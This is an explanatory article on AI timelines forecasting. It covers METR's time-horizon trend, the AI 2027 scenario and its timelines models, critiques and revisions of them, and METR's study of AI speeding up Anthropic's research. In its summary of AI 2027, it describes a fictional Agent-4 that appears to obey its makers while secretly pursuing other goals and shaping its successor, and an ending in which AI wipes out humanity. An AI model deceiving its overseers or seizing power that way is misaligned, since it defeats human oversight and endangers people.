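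In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's horizon on real research tasks is far shorter than METR's trend implies. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. These data are more direct evidence about ordinary work than any benchmark, but employees choose what to give to AI, and they may hand over harder problems as it improves. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where progress had roughly doubled in speed, according to a METR study described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

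### No horizon is known to equal AGI

The data can't determine which horizon counts as AGI, so a forecaster would have to choose one even if METR could measure long horizons perfectly and the trend held. Kwa and colleagues say that an AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the general system Ngo described.

Matching the human testers is not a useful threshold. Measured by the same method, METR's testers had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think this estimate is too low, because METR's payments encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed that figure in April 2025 with a horizon of two hours, but it was still far from able to do most jobs.

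There is an argument that AGI's 50% horizon is infinite, because a system that can do everything human experts can with at least 50% success would succeed at that rate on tasks of any length. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before AGI arrived. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. If each took 5% less, it would become infinite after 80 months. METR has little data on which of these rates is closer to the truth, if either is, and it notes that a similar assumption can move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

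Very long horizons are also hard to define. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and managers, but none of the tasks in METR's January 2026 set did, so it is unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the same feedback as an employee. Sarma and colleagues avoid naming a threshold for AGI by suggesting that officials who assume AGI is far off should reconsider once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own.

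## How AI 2027 and its timelines model were built

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a small group he founded. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style. The team used METR's time horizons to argue that the story's dates were plausible.

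### A story written one period at a time

Kokotajlo had used the method before, in "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 blog post about the next five years of AI. He correctly predicted models that reason step by step before answering, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) lists some of the errors. Kokotajlo put the export controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years after it did, and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. This is a good record for a post published more than a year before ChatGPT, though people remember the post partly because its predictions turned out well.

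The team wrote AI 2027 by describing the first few months, working out what would come next, and carrying on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 AI agents are unreliable as personal assistants but useful to programmers. OpenBrain then trains Agent-1 with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, and by early 2026 the company is making algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. In mid-2026 China starts to nationalise its AI research. Late that year a cheaper version of Agent-1 throws the job market for junior programmers into turmoil. By January 2027 Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in March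 the company has AI that can do all its coding.

Later that year in *AI 2027*, AI takes over the research as well, and each generation helps build the next. Agent-4 appears to obey its makers but secretly pursues other goals, and prepares to shape its successor. AI overtakes people in mid-2027 and by early 2028 is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. In Alexander's summary, AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029.

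The team wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on for fear of losing to China, and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. The team added the "slowdown" ending later to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. There, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models it can control, but a small group of company leaders and officials ends up with enormous power. The team says they were trying to predict events, not recommend them.

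AI 2027 expresses more confidence in its story up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends trends in computing power and benchmark scores. Its account of 2027 relies on a guess about how much AI would speed up its own development, and the scenario says the events of that year could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower.

### Why the story is set in 2027

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when the team started writing in 2024, and they built the story around it. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, but they kept 2027 because it was still his mode and changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster.

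The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's judgement, before the team had finished the timelines model that accompanied the story. The team used the model to check whether 2027 was plausible. Many readers still took the title as a prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely and that their medians were somewhat later.

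### The forecast behind the story

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption to supplies.

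Their simpler method extends METR's trend. In March 2025 the best public model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the horizon for a superhuman coder at one and a half months of work, while Lifland set it at ten years, partly to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. The table shows the dates their central values imply, before adjusting for cost or for AI speeding up research.

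| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The last column shows the dates under superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. This growth brings Lifland's date forward by three years. It also makes the choice of threshold much less important, because the gap between the two forecasters' dates falls from 28 months to eight.

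A simpler example shows why the horizon becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (3.6 months, then 3.24, and so on). The first *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) months. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4 / 0.1, or 40 months. The first seven doublings take about 21 months and the next seven take about 10. The infinitely many doublings after those all fit into the remaining nine months or so.

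Lifland gave this kind of growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Both gave 10% to growth that slows down and the rest to a constant doubling time. A simulation then drew random values from their ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates.

Lifland put more weight on the "benchmarks and gaps" method. It starts from the date when AI roughly matches the best human on METR's RE-Bench, then adds time for each way real work is harder than the benchmark. The table gives the median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates.

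| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

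These medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic had better data on task length and cost than on the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously.

In both methods, AI then speeds up the research. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, with smaller speedups before that. As AI improves, each calendar month therefore covers more months of progress at the 2024 pace.

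The time-horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then allowed for factors outside the models, which moved their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033. FutureSearch's staff argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a model. All three final medians were later than March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the story.

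### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long review of the model and its code. titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and how quickly the doublings shorten, so AI's current ability has no effect on it. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The April model also assumed that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last, with no range of uncertainty and little explanation.

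The model didn't fit the past well either. When titotal ran it backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The superexponential curve also didn't match METR's earlier measurements.

There were only 11 of those measurements, so very different curves could fit them. titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable parameters each, and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

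The benchmarks-and-gaps simulation also used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, instead of the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates. The team had publicised AI 2027 with a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative.

### What the authors corrected and what they defended

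Lifland had already revised the model in May, following suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change was to allow for diminishing returns to research, and the median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. titotal's backwards test then exposed a bug in how the code calculated the speedup from AI research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up algorithmic progress 3.06-fold instead of 1.87-fold.

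Fixing the bug moved the median another nine months later, to November 2029. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the corrections together lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. In total, the median moved by more than two years without any new evidence about AI. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

The team kept the superexponential curve, and Lifland thought they should have given it more than 45%. One of his arguments is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. He also argued that long tasks depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over between long tasks. Going from 1,000 years of work to 2,000 should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two, which depends more on specialised knowledge. The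 team responded to the 15-nanosecond test by saying that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also assume a slower first doubling, which moves the whole curve later.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure. The argument from infinite horizons shows only that growth must speed up eventually if AI ever surpasses people at everything, not that it will speed up within the next ten doublings. Lifland's intuition was that doublings would become substantially easier once tasks took weeks or months, and he acknowledged that the curve was too aggressive at shorter lengths.

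Measurements since then haven't settled whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours a year later. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon is 1.9 hours. METR measured about 3.1 hours for Mythos, more than either curve implied, although it had changed its tasks in the meantime. After one year, the two curves are still too close together for the data to favour one over the other.

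### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025 the team published a replacement model with three stages, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate this date, but the horizon now grows with effective compute instead of with time. The date therefore moves later if investment or chip production slows down, and earlier if AI speeds up research.

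In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste", which means choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it can replace the human researchers too. The third stage covers how quickly AI then improves itself. New ideas get harder to find, but AI also gets better at finding them, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In some simulations AI reaches superintelligence within months, while in others the self-improvement stalls until the company gets more computing power.

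Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of the Automated Coder. In AI 2027, a similar step, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, takes about a year, so he thought the second half of the scenario was unlikely to happen that fast even if the first half came true.

The superexponential assumption remained, but the median reduction per doubling fell from 10% to 8%. In the example above, that change alone lengthens 40 months to 50. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in the METR model, and objects that the dates depend too heavily on the reduction per doubling.

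### Later dates, then earlier ones

The table shows how the two lead forecasters' overall medians have moved. The April 2025 dates are for slightly different milestones, and the later ones are for the Automated Coder.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | New model |
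| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data and some changes of judgement |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and some new data |

In December, the dates moved later mainly because the team had rebuilt the model. The new version gave a median of 2032 for a superhuman coder, compared with 2027 or 2028 before, mostly because it projected a smaller research speedup from AI that could not yet do all the coding. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had changed its forecasts more than new evidence had.

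The forecasts also depended on judgement. With Lifland's parameters the new model gave late 2030, and he added about a year and a half for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. The authors' beliefs had changed less than the model's output. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

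In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier again in April. They had switched to METR's enlarged task set and added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. As evidence from outside the model, they cited the fast-growing revenue of Anthropic's coding agent and the views of AI company researchers who still expected automated research soon.

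A rough calculation can separate the effects of the shorter doubling time and the lower threshold. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. From there, AI would reach three-year tasks about 18 months sooner with a constant doubling time of 4 months than with one of 5.5. Lowering the threshold to one-year tasks brings the date forward another six months. So about a quarter of the change came from Kokotajlo's judgement of what an Automated Coder needs. The shorter doubling time didn't entirely reflect new evidence about AI either, because METR's own estimates had fallen mostly when it changed its tasks.

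### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

By August the team wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs or how superexponential the growth is. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods. Their favourite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate.

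Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Changing the estimate of current uplift makes a much larger difference, as shown in the table, which keeps his other two values fixed.

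| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of the range in a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of the range in the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's employees, April 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. In their surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The team adjusted this to about 3.5 months because one recent model was unusually far above the trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who thought progress was slower. The uplift method therefore depends on an uncertain starting point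 instead of an uncertain threshold, but researchers can at least measure the starting point now.

The other new method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project described a simple version in December, when the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project also noted that every earlier fast-growing technology industry had eventually levelled off, and that it was unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI. In August it used revenue for a narrower purpose, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

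All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and fed the results into the same model of AI research. An error in that model would affect all three.

Each author then weighted the methods to get an overall forecast, assuming AI companies go as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070. His median was January 2030, about the same as in April 2025, because rebuilding the model had moved his forecast later and new evidence in 2026 had moved it earlier by roughly as much.

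## How AI 2027 has been graded

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what happened in 2025 and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Nine months later, the team concluded from a study inside Anthropic that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than in the scenario.

### From a prediction to a pace

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace ratio. The team planned to describe a detailed path, later check whether events were following it, and speed up or slow down the rest of the story to match.

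The ratio for SWE-bench Verified is easy to work out roughly. The best score was 72% at the start, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The actual rise divided by the predicted rise is

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

so AI made about a fifth of the predicted progress. A later check gives a different answer. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, a rise of 8.9 points in nine months. If "mid-2025" ends in August, the scenario had predicted 13 points in five months, and the ratio doubles to 0.38. The prediction may also have been nearly out of reach, because a model that failed only the 82 problems in which OpenAI found faulty tests would score 83.6%.

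Where the scenario gives a date, a grader can instead compare the predicted wait with the actual one. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the team published AI 2027 in April 2025. Companies in the scenario reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October, so the predicted wait was between a third and a half of the actual one.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
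| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Most of the predictions about computing power were on pace. The largest training run was a possible exception, because the team guessed that no company had yet carried out one much bigger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The team was very unsure of this guess because companies reveal so little about their training runs.

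### Why the average could be 58% or 84%

The project's headline averages range from 58% to 66%. To get them, the team grouped the predictions into categories, summarised each category and averaged across categories. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The team preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which would dominate an average of single predictions. The team is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and graders can track capabilities directly. The arithmetic supports this choice, because if the seven compute predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged only 53% to produce a mean of 75%. But grouping gives a category with one or two predictions as much weight as the seven on compute, so a single odd result can change the total substantially.

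The choice of average has a large effect on the dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

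### The authors as graders

The authors wrote the predictions, decided which ones to count and chose how to average them. They put their lowest set of averages in the headline, so they don't seem to have used this freedom to make the scenario look more accurate. However, a slow pace fit what they already believed, because their own timelines had lengthened during 2025.

Their grade also depended on which prediction they compared with reality. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so the model did well on this measure. But the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph they had published alongside the scenario, which was the prediction most readers saw.

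The weakest result was for uplift in software research. Second Thoughts points out that uplift was only 17% of the predicted value by the project's own estimate, and objects that the 65% average mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. The objection is serious because the scenario's account of 2027 depends on uplift. But the predicted and actual values are both the AI 2027 authors' estimates, and the result was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Direct evidence was contradictory. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI doubled their coding speed.

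Qualitative predictions are easier to grade generously, and the authors judged most of theirs to be on pace. In the story, companies advertise AI agents in mid-2025 as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. That fits ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. The authors also counted as correct the prediction that companies would have written rules for their models' behaviour, but admitted it was easy because such rules already existed when AI 2027 came out. One reader complained that they had graded the prediction about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was ahead.

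An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that every prediction timed for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. With that one-month delay, five months of the story took six months of real time, a pace ratio of 0.83.

### Revenue ran ahead

In AI 2027, the leading company's annualised revenue triples from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in July 2026, so at least one of them was at $50 billion or more with five months of the year left. Second Thoughts had put revenue at 80% of the prediction, but a reply from the scenario's side said revenue had since moved ahead.

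Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster than before. Revenue therefore shows that customers value AI more than the scenario predicted, but it doesn't measure how much AI is helping to build better AI.

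### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to answer that question, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). On 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithms, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

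METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the speedup.

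This result depends heavily on Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The Indian Express reports that between July and October Anthropic finished training three more models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

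METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". AI's share is much harder to establish than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. In interviews and informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these figures are right, most of the extra productivity did not turn into faster progress, perhaps because experiments still need scarce computing power.

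Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had already tried to infer the effect from code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the assumption is a strong one, since agents can easily produce long-winded code.

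Part of the acceleration may instead reflect the shift to models trained to reason step by step. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the best fit was two separate trends, with these models improving two to three times as fast as the others. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before Anthropic had released such a model, so it mixes slow early growth with faster growth from 2025. A low baseline makes the later rate look faster by comparison, and METR listed an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Another reason, which Chan and Huamani mention in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*, is that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that software can grade.

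METR might also have underestimated the acceleration. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

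### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and METR was allowed to say so. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore describes uncertainty in one public measure, while the judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up rests largely on material that outsiders can't check.

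Critics quoted by Mother Jones also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR did contradict Anthropic in this case, saying that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration.

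*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published with what METR read. In public, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was literally true but gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was to its threshold. METR concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

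### Five months ahead of the scenario

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published its report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from the report that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. We get a similar number, 2^0.8 or about 1.74, if we assume that progress has doubled in speed and that AI accounts for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation gives 1.2 from the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 from the top.

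Lifland and colleagues found this to be five months ahead of AI 2027, which would put the same speed-up in about April 2027 in the scenario. They stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI does not yet increase much. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half of progress, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026 and 3 times as fast in January 2027. This cruder conversion gives a lead of only a month or two, so the five-month figure depends on how one converts between algorithmic and overall speed-ups.

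In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. If METR is right that this happened, the forecast gets a log score worse than 3.2.

All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for the easier Automated Coder milestone had been January 2030. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

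| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
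| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The authors got the earliest date by discarding the model's simulated histories that did not match the new estimate. In the typical remaining history, AI already chooses experiments as well as a median human researcher by September 2026, so full automation follows within months. The dates moved later when the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the remaining histories.

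Filtering treats 1.7 as known, although METR's estimate has a wide range. A forecaster who had any confidence in the August model should conclude that the true speed-up is probably lower than 1.7, because the lower values in that range were much more likely under that model. The authors investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly and warned that the new calculations might contain errors.

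The other methods agree better with one another, but most of them use data from Anthropic. If the company's staff overestimate their uplift, or if its benchmark scores exaggerate what the models can do, several of the dates should be later. Most of the simple extrapolations also err toward dates that are too late, because they ignore the possibility that automation will speed up progress further.

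### Behind the scenario and gaining on it

The February and November results cover different periods. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months from April to December 2025 would cover about six months of the story, leaving reality three months behind. If the pace then doubled to 1.3 times the scenario's 2025 pace, the next ten months would cover 13 months of the story, and reality would almost catch up by the end of October 2026. This calculation is generous because the scenario also speeds up during 2026 and METR studied only one company.

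The two results also measure different things. February's average included benchmarks, valuations and data centres, while November's five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up AI development, the measure on which the scenario had done worst nine months earlier. By other measures, AI was probably still behind the scenario. A central run of the April 2025 model, at the scenario's speed, reaches an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR's figure for Mythos in March was 3.1 hours, so the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks to reach 120 hours by December.

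Naam's data on real work at OpenAI and Google also show AI well behind the scenario, but they include little if anything from Anthropic, so they don't directly contradict METR's study. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. AI may therefore be speeding up research more than the scenario predicted while being worse than predicted at long independent projects. If so, the remaining steps to a Superhuman AI Researcher could take longer than an extrapolation of the speed-up suggests, because a company can't dismiss its researchers while they still have to choose AI's tasks and check its work.

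### Replies to the November estimates

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

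Forecasters disagreed about how surprising METR's report was. Zvi records that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 six weeks before the report, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi therefore argues that people who were shocked in November had ignored earlier evidence. His own forecast is more cautious than the AI Futures Project's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

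Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, went further and saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very many people within six months. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion said that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

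Later in November, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed using it to monitor the pace of AI development. The figures could help outsiders look for a similar acceleration at a second company. But they cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the recent progress in coding and research has come from later stages.

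## The gradual disempowerment scenario of Kulveit and colleagues

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system deceives anyone. Companies, governments and media could replace people with AI one role at a time, each time for sensible reasons, until people no longer had any influence over these institutions. In AI 2027, by contrast, people lose control because an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Kulveit and colleagues released a first version in January 2025. A peer-reviewed version, "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", appeared that July at the machine learning conference ICML as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment.

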